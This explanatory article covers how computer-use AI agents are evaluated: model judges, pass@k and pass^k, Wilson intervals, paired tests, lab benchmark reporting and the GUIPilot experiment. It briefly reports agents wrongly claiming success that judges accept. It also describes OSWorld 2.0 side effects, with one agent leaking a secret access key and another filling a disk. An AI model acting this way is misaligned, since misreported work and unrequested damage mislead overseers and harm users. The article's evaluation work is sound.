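If nobody has written a program to check whether a task was completed, a model can judge the run. It typically receives the instruction, a few screenshots, and the agent's actions and reasoning, and outputs "success" or "fail".

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs from the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people had labeled each run, and two senior reviewers had settled any disagreements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of runs. On 284 especially hard runs, it matched 69.7%, the same as a judge that always answered "fail".

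Across all models, failed runs wrongly accepted as successes outnumbered successful runs wrongly rejected by three to one. The older GPT-4o accepted 31% of the failed runs in the full set and 83% of those in the hard set.

Judges seem to rely mainly on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points and 22.7% of their verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. A judge that relies on the text will tend to believe an agent that wrongly reports success. Judges still need some screenshots, though. When Dong and colleagues removed all of them, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10.

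Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison between agents. Let *q* be an agent's true success rate, *a* the share of successful runs that the judge accepts and *b* the share of failed runs that it accepts. The measured success rate is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

For Claude Opus 4.8, *a* was 91.1% and *b* was 11.1%. With these values, an agent that actually succeeds in 20% of its tasks would appear to succeed in 27%, and one that succeeds in 90% would appear to succeed in 83%. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 70 percentage points to 56. Because *a* and *b* vary with the tasks and the agents, a simple correction isn't enough.

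Using more judges helps little, because they tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote among the best three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge. Judges are also inconsistent. Sun and colleagues found that 6% to 9% of verdicts changed when the same model judged the same run again with some randomness. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

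A better procedure can help more than extra votes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier. A model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it cannot adapt them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. Finally, it scores the criteria, looks for actions nobody requested and gives a verdict.

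In a set of 140 web runs, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% of those that people had judged failures, while the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark accepted 45% and WebJudge accepted 22%. On a second set of 106 runs, the figures were 8%, 60% and 40%. But the Universal Verifier also rejected almost a third of the runs that people had accepted.

The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark score. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, a small model, the rates were 74.6% and 37.9%. The true rates probably lie in between, because WebVoyager's judge is too lenient and the Universal Verifier is too strict.

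All these comparisons treat human verdicts as the truth, but people disagree as well. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e)/(1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and *p*_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the second set of runs, kappa was 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the human labels, and between 0.53 and 0.57 among the human reviewers. The verifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though their own agreement was modest.

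People also overlook failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed the reviewers the verifier's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the verifier. But Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs from an older collection that human experts had labeled as successes, and considered 8 of them failures.

Some disagreements are about what counts as success. Sun and colleagues fail an agent that gives the right answer without finding or checking it on the screen, whereas a program that compares answers would accept a lucky guess. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy. They assume that most users care mainly about getting the table, but a user with credit at Resy might also care which service the agent uses.

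The 15.3% estimate for wrong failure verdicts also depends on such judgments. On the 104 runs that all four judges reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts was 7.7% according to Claude Sonnet, 13.5% according to both GPT-5.5 and one group of people, and 20.2% according to the other group.

### Step limits, impossible tasks and side effects

A run that needs one step more than the benchmark allows usually fails, but a higher limit doesn't always raise the score. In one configuration that Gan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 kept a written memory of its progress. The checking program accepted 49 of its 165 runs with a limit of 15 steps, but only 43 with a limit of 25. After human review, the totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the checking program. Extra steps may give an agent more chances to leave a correct page or to add an answer in a form that the program rejects.

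On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

An agent can do everything right and still fail the user if the task is impossible. Rosset and colleagues therefore judge a run in two ways. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent worked, ignoring obstacles outside its control, such as a sold-out product. An agent that finds the right product but has no password to log in can get a full process score and still fail on outcome. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of runs by process and 39.9% by outcome. The process score is more useful for improving the agent, while customers can use the outcome verdicts to see how often the job gets done.

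Side effects can turn an apparent success into a failure, but only if the checker looks for them. *OSWorld 2.0* adds separate checks for side effects to some tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but published a secret access key along with it. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. Rosset and colleagues include side effects in the verdict itself. If an agent buys the right product but adds an unrequested warranty, they count the outcome as a failure, although a program that only checked the order for the product would accept it.

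## What do one-trial and multi-trial success rates measure?

A checker's verdict covers one run of one task, so testers measure reliability by running each task several times and combining the verdicts into a score. The same runs can produce a very high or very low score, depending on the formula.

The one-trial success rate is the share of single attempts that succeed. Testers who run each task several times take the average over all runs, and many of them call the result pass@1. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. When *k* is 1, both equal the one-trial success rate. As *k* grows, pass@*k* tends to rise and pass^*k* tends to fall.

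Both measures come from outside GUI research. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made pass@*k* widely known in 2021 with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which measured how often a model wrote at least one working program in several tries. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. A company needs such an agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it.

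### Estimating both measures from recorded runs

Suppose a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed. The estimates for that task are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The tester calculates the estimates for each task and then averages them over all tasks.

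The formulas give probabilities for *k* runs picked at random from those recorded. With ten runs, seven successes and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible picks. Of these, 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. Only one pick contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992.

Cubing the observed rate of 70% is simpler and gives 0.343, but this method overstates reliability on average. Suppose an agent has exactly a 50% chance at a task, so that two runs both succeed 25% of the time. A tester who runs the task twice will see two successes in a quarter of cases, one in half of them and none in the remaining quarter. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 respectively, which average 0.375 when weighted by how often each case occurs. The counting formula gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so its average is the correct 0.25.

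The tester needs at least *k* runs of each task, and more are better. With exactly *k* runs, every task scores either 0 or 1 on both measures.

### Two agents with the same average

An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the others has the same expected one-trial success rate as an agent with a 70% chance of solving any task on each try. Repeating each task can reveal the difference, because only the second agent can succeed on some trials of a task and fail on others.

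| Agent | One trial | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Erratic | 0.70 | 0.973 | 0.343 | over 0.999 | 0.028 |

The erratic agent fails three times in a row with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so it succeeds at least once with probability 0.973. It succeeds all three times with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The steady agent's results stay the same however many times it repeats a task.

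These two agents are the extremes. Any agent whose runs are independent and succeed 70% of the time on average has a pass^3 between 0.343 and 0.70 and a pass@3 between 0.70 and 0.973. The closer both figures are to 0.70, the more the agent's failures cluster in particular tasks.

### Where the failures of real agents cluster

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeatedly ran Agent S3, a computer-use agent, with GPT-5 on the desktop tasks of OSWorld. In ten runs, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks only some of the time and about 22% never.

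In a separate experiment with three runs per task, the same agent had an average success rate of 57.6%. If it had that same chance of success on every task, ten runs would produce at least one success on almost every task and ten successes on only 0.4% of them. The agent is far less erratic than that, but its results still varied between runs on two tasks in five.

The three-run experiment also included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5. The last column below shows what pass^3 would be if a model were equally likely to succeed at every task.

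| Model | One trial | pass^3 | pass^3 with equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 0.576 | 0.454 | 0.191 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.508 | 0.357 | 0.131 |

Claude failed at least once in three trials on 39% of the tasks. If every task had been equally likely to fail, the same number of failures would have been spread over 65% of them, so its failures are quite strongly concentrated in certain tasks. The table doesn't show how many tasks Claude never solved. Tasks it solved every time contribute 61.2 points of its 70.2% average, so tasks it solved once or twice must contribute the other 9 points. These tasks make up 14% of the benchmark if Claude solved each of them twice and 27% if it solved each once, which leaves between 12% and 25% that it never solved.

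Dividing pass^3 by the one-trial rate gives the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task will succeed again in both of the next two runs. This chance is 87% for Claude, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi. If Claude were equally likely to succeed at every task, its figure would be 49%. One successful run is therefore evidence that an agent can do a task, but even Claude would fail at least once in the next two runs on about one such task in eight.

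Some of the clustering may come from flaws in the benchmark. If a task is broken or its checker rejects a valid result, every run fails, and the task looks like one the agent can't do.

Agents show a similar gap in other kinds of work. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents ten times on each of 15 tasks in ParaView, a program for displaying scientific data. The coding agents, which work through commands instead of the graphical interface, reached a pass@10 of nearly 1. However, pass^*k* fell steeply for every agent, and only the best agent stayed above zero beyond four runs. A run passed if a model judge gave it at least half marks, so a stricter threshold would have lowered these rates further.

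*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on 97 industrial data analysis tasks, with three attempts per task and no graphical interface. Across models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. The distinction therefore still matters for newer models, at least for long analytical work.

### Choosing a measure

A high pass@*k* is useful if failed attempts do no harm and a checker can identify a successful attempt. Programming often meets both conditions, because a developer can run the same tests on ten candidate programs and keep one that passes. An agent could likewise edit ten copies of a spreadsheet on ten virtual machines. But an agent that attempts "Buy 100 shares" ten times in a live account could buy 1,000 shares.

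The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on how well the checker recognizes a success. Agent S3's pass@10 of 78% is the success rate a user would get from ten attempts with a checker that always recognizes one. A user who picked one of the ten results at random would get only the one-trial rate.

For unattended use, pass^*k* is usually more informative. The owner of an agent that pays a bill every month might look at pass^12, the chance of a year without a failure. The right *k* depends on how many times the agent will do the job before anyone checks on it.

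Still, the one-trial rate is sometimes enough even for unattended work. If every failure takes ten minutes to tidy up, the expected cleanup time depends only on the average number of failures. An agent with a 90% one-trial rate fails an average of 1.2 times in 12 runs, whether or not the failures cluster. Clustering matters when a single failure would spoil the whole series.

Random errors by the checker distort both measures, and the distortion grows with *k*. If a checker rejects 5% of good runs at random, an agent that always succeeds gets a one-trial rate of 95% but a pass^10 of only 60%. If the checker instead accepts 5% of bad runs, an agent that never succeeds gets a pass@10 of 40%. Errors of this size are realistic, given how often the model judges that Sun and colleagues tested gave different verdicts on the same run. A checker that rejects every valid result on one task in twenty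 does less damage, because it lowers a perfect agent's score by five points at any *k*.

### Retries with feedback

Success within *k* trials is the share of commands that an agent has carried out by its *k*-th attempt. The agent stops as soon as it succeeds, and after a failure it may learn something before it tries again. If *p* is the share of commands that succeed at the first attempt, and *r* is the share of the remaining commands that succeed at the second, success within two trials is

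*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

With *p* = 0.7, the erratic agent has *r* = 0.7 and a success rate of 0.91 within two attempts, which equals its pass@2. The steady agent has *r* = 0, so its rate stays at 0.70. If useful feedback raises *r* to 0.9, the rate is 0.97, higher than any agent with a one-trial rate of 0.7 could reach in two independent attempts.

The multi-trial success rate differs from pass@*k*, which assumes that every attempt starts afresh and without knowledge of earlier ones. A retry may begin on the screen the failed attempt left behind, and its success depends partly on the quality of the feedback. In the retry experiments of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, for example, feedback that explained a failure helped more than a bare notice of failure.

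Retrying a command only when it fails does not measure pass^*k*, because the tester moves on after a success and never learns whether the command would succeed again. To measure pass^*k*, the tester has to treat the agent and its retries as one system and run the whole procedure several times from the start. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this and reported pass^3 for agents with up to five retries.

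### How precise is a success rate?

A success rate from a small test is only a rough estimate of the rate on similar tasks. The usual 95% confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate, works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If an agent succeeds in ten out of ten tasks, this interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the agent's true success rate could be lower.

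The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a success rate *p* over *N* independent trials, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))]/(1 + *z*²/*N*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten tasks give an interval from 72% to 100%. Seven in ten give 40% to 89%, and 70 in 100 give 60% to 78%.

The Wilson formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each and counts 700 successes. With *N* = 1,000, the Wilson interval is 67% to 73%. That interval is correct for the erratic agent, which has the same chance of success on every run. The steady agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so the 900 runs after the first 100 add no information, and its interval should still be 60% to 78%.

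More generally, the variance of the average over *T* tasks with *n* runs each is

*B*/*T* + *W*/(*Tn*)

where *B* is the variance in the agent's chance of success from task to task, and *W* is the average variance from run to run on the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. A company that will use an agent for the same 100 routines and nothing else can ignore *B*, however, because it has already tested every task it cares about.

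The ParaView experiment has many runs but few tasks. One of the coding agents, Codex CLI, finished all 150 of its runs without an explicit error. The lower Wilson limit for its completion rate would be 97.5% if the runs were independent, but it is only 80% if the 15 tasks are treated as the sample.

Even different tasks can be too similar to treat as independent. The 97 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* come from 15 industrial cases, so Peng and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole cases. They repeatedly draw cases at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score to see how much it varies. In one analysis, the 13 models made 676 decisions at points where a failed check meant they should stop or change course, and they chose correctly 19% of the time. Treating the decisions as independent would give an interval of about 16% to 22%, but resampling by case gives 8% to 30%.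 Desktop benchmarks probably have a milder version of this problem, since many of their tasks use the same few programs.

### Comparing two settings on the same tasks

Testers often want to know whether a change, such as a new prompt, makes an agent more reliable. If they run the same tasks before and after the change, they can compare results task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't obscure the effect of the change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two such paired tests.

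McNemar's test, from 1947, looks only at tasks that change category. Here a task counts as reliably solved if every run succeeds. Let *g* be the number of tasks that become reliably solved after the change, and *l* the number that stop being so. The test statistic is

*χ*² = (*g* − *l*)²/(*g* + *l*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If an agent gains 30 tasks and loses 10, the statistic is 10, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If it gains 110 and loses 90, the net gain is also 20, but the statistic is only 2. With so many tasks changing in both directions, a difference of 20 could easily be chance.

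The Wilcoxon signed-rank test includes a task that goes from zero to two successes in three runs, which McNemar's test leaves out. The tester subtracts the old number of successes from the new one for each task, drops the unchanged tasks, and ranks the rest by the size of the change. Tasks with equal changes share the average of their ranks. The test statistic is the sum of the ranks for the improved tasks. Suppose five tasks change by +1, +1, −1, +2 and +3. The three smallest changes each get rank 2, and the others get ranks 4 and 5. The improved tasks then have a rank sum of 13 out of 15, compared with 7.5 expected by chance. But five changed tasks are too few for significance in a two-sided test, even if all of them improve.

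The Wilcoxon test and McNemar's test can disagree about whether an agent improved. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents a plan based on their earlier runs, GPT-5 improved significantly by the Wilcoxon test but not by McNemar's, because many of its gains were partial. Kimi had the opposite result. It reliably solved a net 19 more tasks, but its average success rate rose only from 55.5% to 56.7%, so it must have lost successes on other tasks. Kimi's change may be more valuable to an owner who can choose which tasks to delegate.

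Counting an experiment as positive when either of the two tests is significant also raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%, possibly to nearly 10%. A result that only just passes one test is therefore weak evidence.

### What the laboratories report

Companies rarely give enough detail for such calculations when they announce new models. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model released in November 2026, lists a computer-use score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, compared with 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the page, these are partial scores from an offline set of tasks, with each model at its highest available effort. The page doesn't give the number of runs or the step limit, and refers readers to the system card, a longer technical document, for the methods.

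A partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. It is not a one-trial success rate and can't be used to calculate pass@*k* or pass^*k*. On the earlier OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% but fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results.

Ranking by partial score can give the opposite order from ranking by full completion. Steel.dev lists the agent Simular Sai with a partial score of 73.0% and full completion of 28.25%. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*, the model Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score, 69.56%, but completes more of the tasks, 39.25%. Someone who needs finished work would probably prefer Muse Spark, although the two results come from different testers.

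OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, so small differences in full completion mean little. If Fable 5.1's 41.7% came from one run of all 108, its 95% Wilson interval would be 33% to 51%. Snorkel's leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 5, with 36.89% full completion at high effort and 33.33% at the next level up, "xhigh". Its partial scores rise from 68.92% to 73.11% between the same two levels. The drop in full completion could easily be noise.

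Reporting only the best of several settings also distorts results, because the highest score tends to be too high by chance. Steel.dev describes GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 as its highest score at any effort level. If five settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors, each with a standard error of four points, the highest score would on average be almost five points too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because all settings are tested on the same tasks.

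The number of runs is easier to find for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, has columns for the step limit, the number of runs and the standard deviation. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% there in a single run with up to 100 steps. Its standard deviation is listed as 0.0, but one run can't show how much the score varies. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, gives 85.0% for the same model as an average over five runs. Averaging makes the score more precise, but it doesn't show how many tasks the model solved all five times.

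Step limits and test versions also vary. OSWorld 2.0 allows 500 steps by default, five times the limit in that OSWorld-Verified entry. OpenAI reports time instead of steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Fable 5.1 scored 5.6 points higher in Anthropic's table for version 2.1 than on OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher. Because the models are the same, these gains reflect different tasks or test conditions.

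Comparisons between companies also combine results from different testers. Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it generally takes other developers' figures from their publications or from public leaderboards, and reruns the tests only in some cases. A paired test is then impossible without the other company's result for each task. If every company published the number of runs and full successes for each task, readers could calculate pass@*k* and pass^*k* and run the paired tests themselves.

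## What does a test with 90 successes at once and 99 within two trials show?

Liu and colleagues built GUIPilot to find bugs that general testing tools overlook. Before developers build an app, designers often draw mock-ups of its screens and note how the user gets from one to the next. Testers later compare the finished app with the mock-ups, which is slow by hand. GUIPilot checks for widgets that are missing, added or altered, and carries out the transitions to check whether the app arrives at the right screens. In a trading app with 32 million users, it found nine discrepancies, and the company's experts confirmed all of them.

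The VLM turns the description of a transition into actions. If it clicks the wrong button, GUIPilot may report a bug in an app that works properly. Liu and colleagues therefore tested this ability separately and presented the results in June 2025 at ISSTA, a conference on software testing.

Since real mock-ups are hard to obtain, Liu and colleagues made their own from 80 of the top free apps on Google Play, in the business, communication, finance and social categories. Four people with experience in software development worked through two scenarios in each app, such as following a social account, and recorded every screen and action. This produced 160 mock-ups with an average of eight screens each. The researchers kept 100 of them and picked one transition at random from each.

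For each transition, GPT-4o received the command and a numbered screenshot. It reached the correct outcome in 90 cases on the first trial and in 99 within two trials. The remaining command failed because the detector had missed the widget.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun with a newer model. Grounding has improved a lot since GPT-4o, so the 90% first-trial success rate probably understates what current agents can do.

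### How precise are the results?

Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Applying the Wilson formula to their counts gives these:

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first trial | 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| Success within two trials | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| First failures repaired on the second trial | 9 of 10 | 90% | 59.6% to 98.2% |

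The usual 95% interval for 99 successes in 100 would run from 97% to 101%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The interval also tends to be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that with 100 items, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.6% of the time with 15 items and 94.6% with 100.

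The intervals in the table are probably still a little too narrow, because the 100 transitions come from at most 80 apps. At least 20 apps must have supplied two transitions each, and confusing icons in one app could cause both of its transitions to fail.

### When does a screen count as correct?

GUIPilot has a rule for deciding whether the app has reached the expected screen. It matches the widgets on the new screen with those in the mock-up, going from top to bottom and from left to right. Each matched pair gets a similarity score of at most 1, which is the product of four factors: how close the two widgets are in position, in area, in the ratio of width to height, and in type. A difference in type halves the score. The similarity of the two screens is then

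*S* = (sum of the scores of all matched pairs)/(number of widgets in the mock-up)

and the new screen passes if *S* is at least 0.73. Suppose a mock-up has ten widgets. If eight of them have a perfect match and two have none, *S* is 0.8 and the screen passes. With only seven perfect matches, it fails.

A fixed rule seems better than asking the VLM. When Liu and colleagues had the VLM list the differences between two screens, no more than 12% of the differences it reported were real for any kind of change.

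However, the rule doesn't compare text. If the command is "click on the first suggestion" and the model opens the second one, the resulting page may have the same layout as the correct page and a similarity close to 1. GUIPilot compares text and colors in a separate check of each screen, but that check isn't part of *S*. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they used this rule or a person to judge GPT-4o's 100 transitions. If they used the rule, some of the successes could be wrong pages with layouts similar to the correct ones.

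They also tuned the threshold on the same 100 mock-ups. To do this, they introduced an error into one transition of each mock-up, so that the app returned to the previous screen or a different widget triggered the action. They chose 0.73 because it best balanced missed errors and false alarms. GUIPilot then caught all 100 errors without a false alarm, but a threshold usually works better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

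### The retry rule

If the screen does not change after an action, GUIPilot sends the model a prompt stating that its answer was incorrect and asking whether it is sure about the widget and whether the action is one of those allowed. This repeats until the screen changes or the model reaches a limit on the number of interactions.

This feedback doesn't indicate which part of the answer was wrong or what the model should do instead. Still, an unchanged screen can be a useful clue, as in the prompt's example of the empty password field.

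A wrong click that changes the screen won't trigger the rule. If the command is to open the settings and the model taps a profile picture, the app opens the profile and the cycle ends. GUIPilot can detect the mistake by comparing the profile page with the mock-up, but it would report it as a bug in the app. An agent in ordinary use has no mock-up, so it would need another way to detect that it is on the wrong page.

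The rule can also reject a correct action if the software checks the screen before a slow page has loaded. The model would then receive feedback that the action was wrong, and might click something else just as the new page appears.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether the second trials used this feedback. If the trials did, the nine repaired failures must all have left the screen unchanged. Such failures are the easiest to repair, because the agent has nothing to undo. If the testers just reran the failed commands, the result shows only the effect of a second attempt.

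### Reflection or a second draw?

Liu and colleagues take the rise from 90 to 99 as a sign that self-reflection loops could improve accuracy. But two independent attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, would give the same result:

1 − 0.1² = 0.99

Separating the two explanations would require retrying the failed commands without feedback as well, but the test did not include this control.

The calculation assumes that all commands are equally difficult, but the command with the undetected widget would probably fail every time. Suppose instead that this command always fails and that each of the other 99 has a 10 in 11 chance of success, so that 90 succeed on average. If nine of those 99 fail at first, the probability that all nine succeed on a second attempt without feedback is (10/11)⁹, or 42%. Chance alone could therefore easily produce 99 successes within two trials.

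However, commands that fail once are usually harder than average, so a blind retry should repair fewer of them. Three experiments outside GUIPilot give an idea of how many. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini fix real bugs in Python programs and retried each failure with the original prompt. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that split a large problem into smaller ones. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had the grounding model GTA1-7B find the same targets on ScreenSpot-Pro twice, adding a narrow border around the screenshot the second time.

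The last column of the table shows the success rate within two attempts if every item were equally difficult.

| Experiment | First attempt | Failures repaired by a blind retry | Within two attempts | With equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 59.7% | 29.8% | 71.7% | 83.7% |
| *DecompGym* | 87.8% | 56.3% | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 49.8% | 15.3% | 57.5% | 74.8% |

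In all three, a blind retry repaired far fewer failures than it would have if every task were equally difficult. *DecompGym* has the first-attempt rate closest to GUIPilot's. If a blind retry had the same 56% chance of repairing each of GPT-4o's ten failures, the probability of it repairing nine or more would be only about 3%. This is some evidence that the second trials benefited from feedback, but it depends on comparing very different tasks. GPT-4o may have failed some of the simple phone commands only because it misread a number, and a second attempt would often correct that.

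Feedback as brief as GUIPilot's may not help much. Ye and colleagues tested telling the model only that its previous attempt had failed, and found no significant improvement over a blind retry. With this notice, the larger GPT-5.4's repair rate was 7.1 points lower than with a blind retry. GPT-5.4 mini's repair rate was 12.2 points higher with a record of the failed attempt than with the notice alone. GUIPilot's feedback is only slightly more specific than the notice, since it also directs the model's attention to the widget and the action.

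More detailed feedback clearly helped in *DecompGym*. After a failure, a model read a judge's explanation and wrote advice for the next attempt, which also received the previous program. Retrying once this way repaired 94 of 119 failures, while a fresh attempt repaired 67. GPT-6 Luna was an exception, solving 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with this reflection step and 76 without it.

In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on computer tasks. They gave each of three models up to six trials on MiniWoB, a set of small web exercises, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After a failure, the agent either started again with no memory of it or received a written reflection on what had gone wrong. Both versions shared the same first trial, so neither had a luckier start.

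Reflection led to more successes than blind retries in four of the six combinations of model and test, and to fewer in the other two. On WebShop, it raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55% but lowered that of GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 46%. In one case, reflection kept an agent pursuing the wrong approach through all six trials, while an agent retrying blindly chose a different product and succeeded at once. An improvement on the second trial is therefore weak evidence for reflection unless the testers also run blind retries.

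The same comparison on phone commands would need a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in *DecompGym*, testers would need roughly 60 commands that fail on the first try, each retried both with and without feedback. If one command in ten fails on the first try, testers would have to run about 600 commands.

### What the sample leaves out

Liu and colleagues dropped 60 of the 160 mock-ups because the apps changed too often or blocked automated interaction. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but it also removes apps that could cause an agent trouble in practice. In the worst case, if GPT-4o had failed on a transition from each of the 60, its first-trial success rate would have been 56% instead of 90%. An app that changes often isn't necessarily hard to use, but an agent will fail on an app that blocks it, however well it understands the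 command.

Each command also covers only one transition and starts from the right screen, so the experiment doesn't show how often GPT-4o could complete a whole scenario of about eight screens or find its way to the first one. For the trading app, Liu and colleagues had to add the route to the starting screen by hand because the designers' mock-ups didn't include it.

They also didn't repeat the successful commands, so the experiment can't be used to estimate pass^*k*. Even the 99% within two trials would be hard to match in ordinary use, because the user would often have to notice the failure before the agent could try again.

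Liu and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4o did worse on crowded screens. They sorted the transitions into five groups by the number of widgets on the screen, from up to 10 to more than 40, and found that success did not fall as the number rose. But most screens had between 10 and 30 widgets, and the chart shows each group's size only by the shade of its bar. There were only ten first-trial failures, an average of two per group. If the most crowded group had ten screens, one more failure would lower its success rate by ten points. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate decline on crowded screens.

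## What happens when the detector misses the widget?

GUIPilot's one lasting failure was on a command whose widget the detector had missed, so GPT-4o had no number to choose for that widget. Liu and colleagues do not report what the model answered instead.

Repeating the attempt would not have helped, because a detector such as YOLOv8 returns the same boxes each time it processes the same screenshot.

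### The ceiling on success

Let *m* be the share of commands whose widget the detector misses every time, and *q* the chance that an attempt at any other command fails. A command succeeds within *k* independent trials if its widget is on the list and at least one attempt works. The success rate is therefore

(1 − *m*)(1 − *q*ᵏ)

With more trials, *q*ᵏ shrinks towards zero and the rate approaches 1 − *m*, but it can't go higher.

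In GUIPilot's test, *m* was 0.01 and the first-trial success rate was 90%, so *q* was 1/11. The formula gives a success rate of 98.2% within two trials and 98.9% within three, and the rate can never exceed 99%. GPT-4o reached 99% on its second trial, so a third could not have raised its success rate.

A first-trial rate of 90% is compatible with very different ceilings:

| Widgets always missed | One trial | Two trials | Three trials | Ceiling |
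|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |

One miss in 100 commands is thin evidence about *m*, whose 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

### How many widgets does the detector find?

Testers evaluate a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Liu and colleagues count a widget as found if the IoU is above 0.5, and recall is the share of widgets found.

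Liu and colleagues report that GUIPilot's detector had an average recall of 0.588 on about 420 screens it had not trained on. That figure is probably a mistake, because it is the average of their precision figures for the seven widget types, while the recall figures average 0.672. Recall averaged 0.712 across the four types that respond to the user: 0.715 for text buttons, 0.804 for icon buttons, 0.817 for buttons with both text and an icon, and only 0.511 for input boxes.

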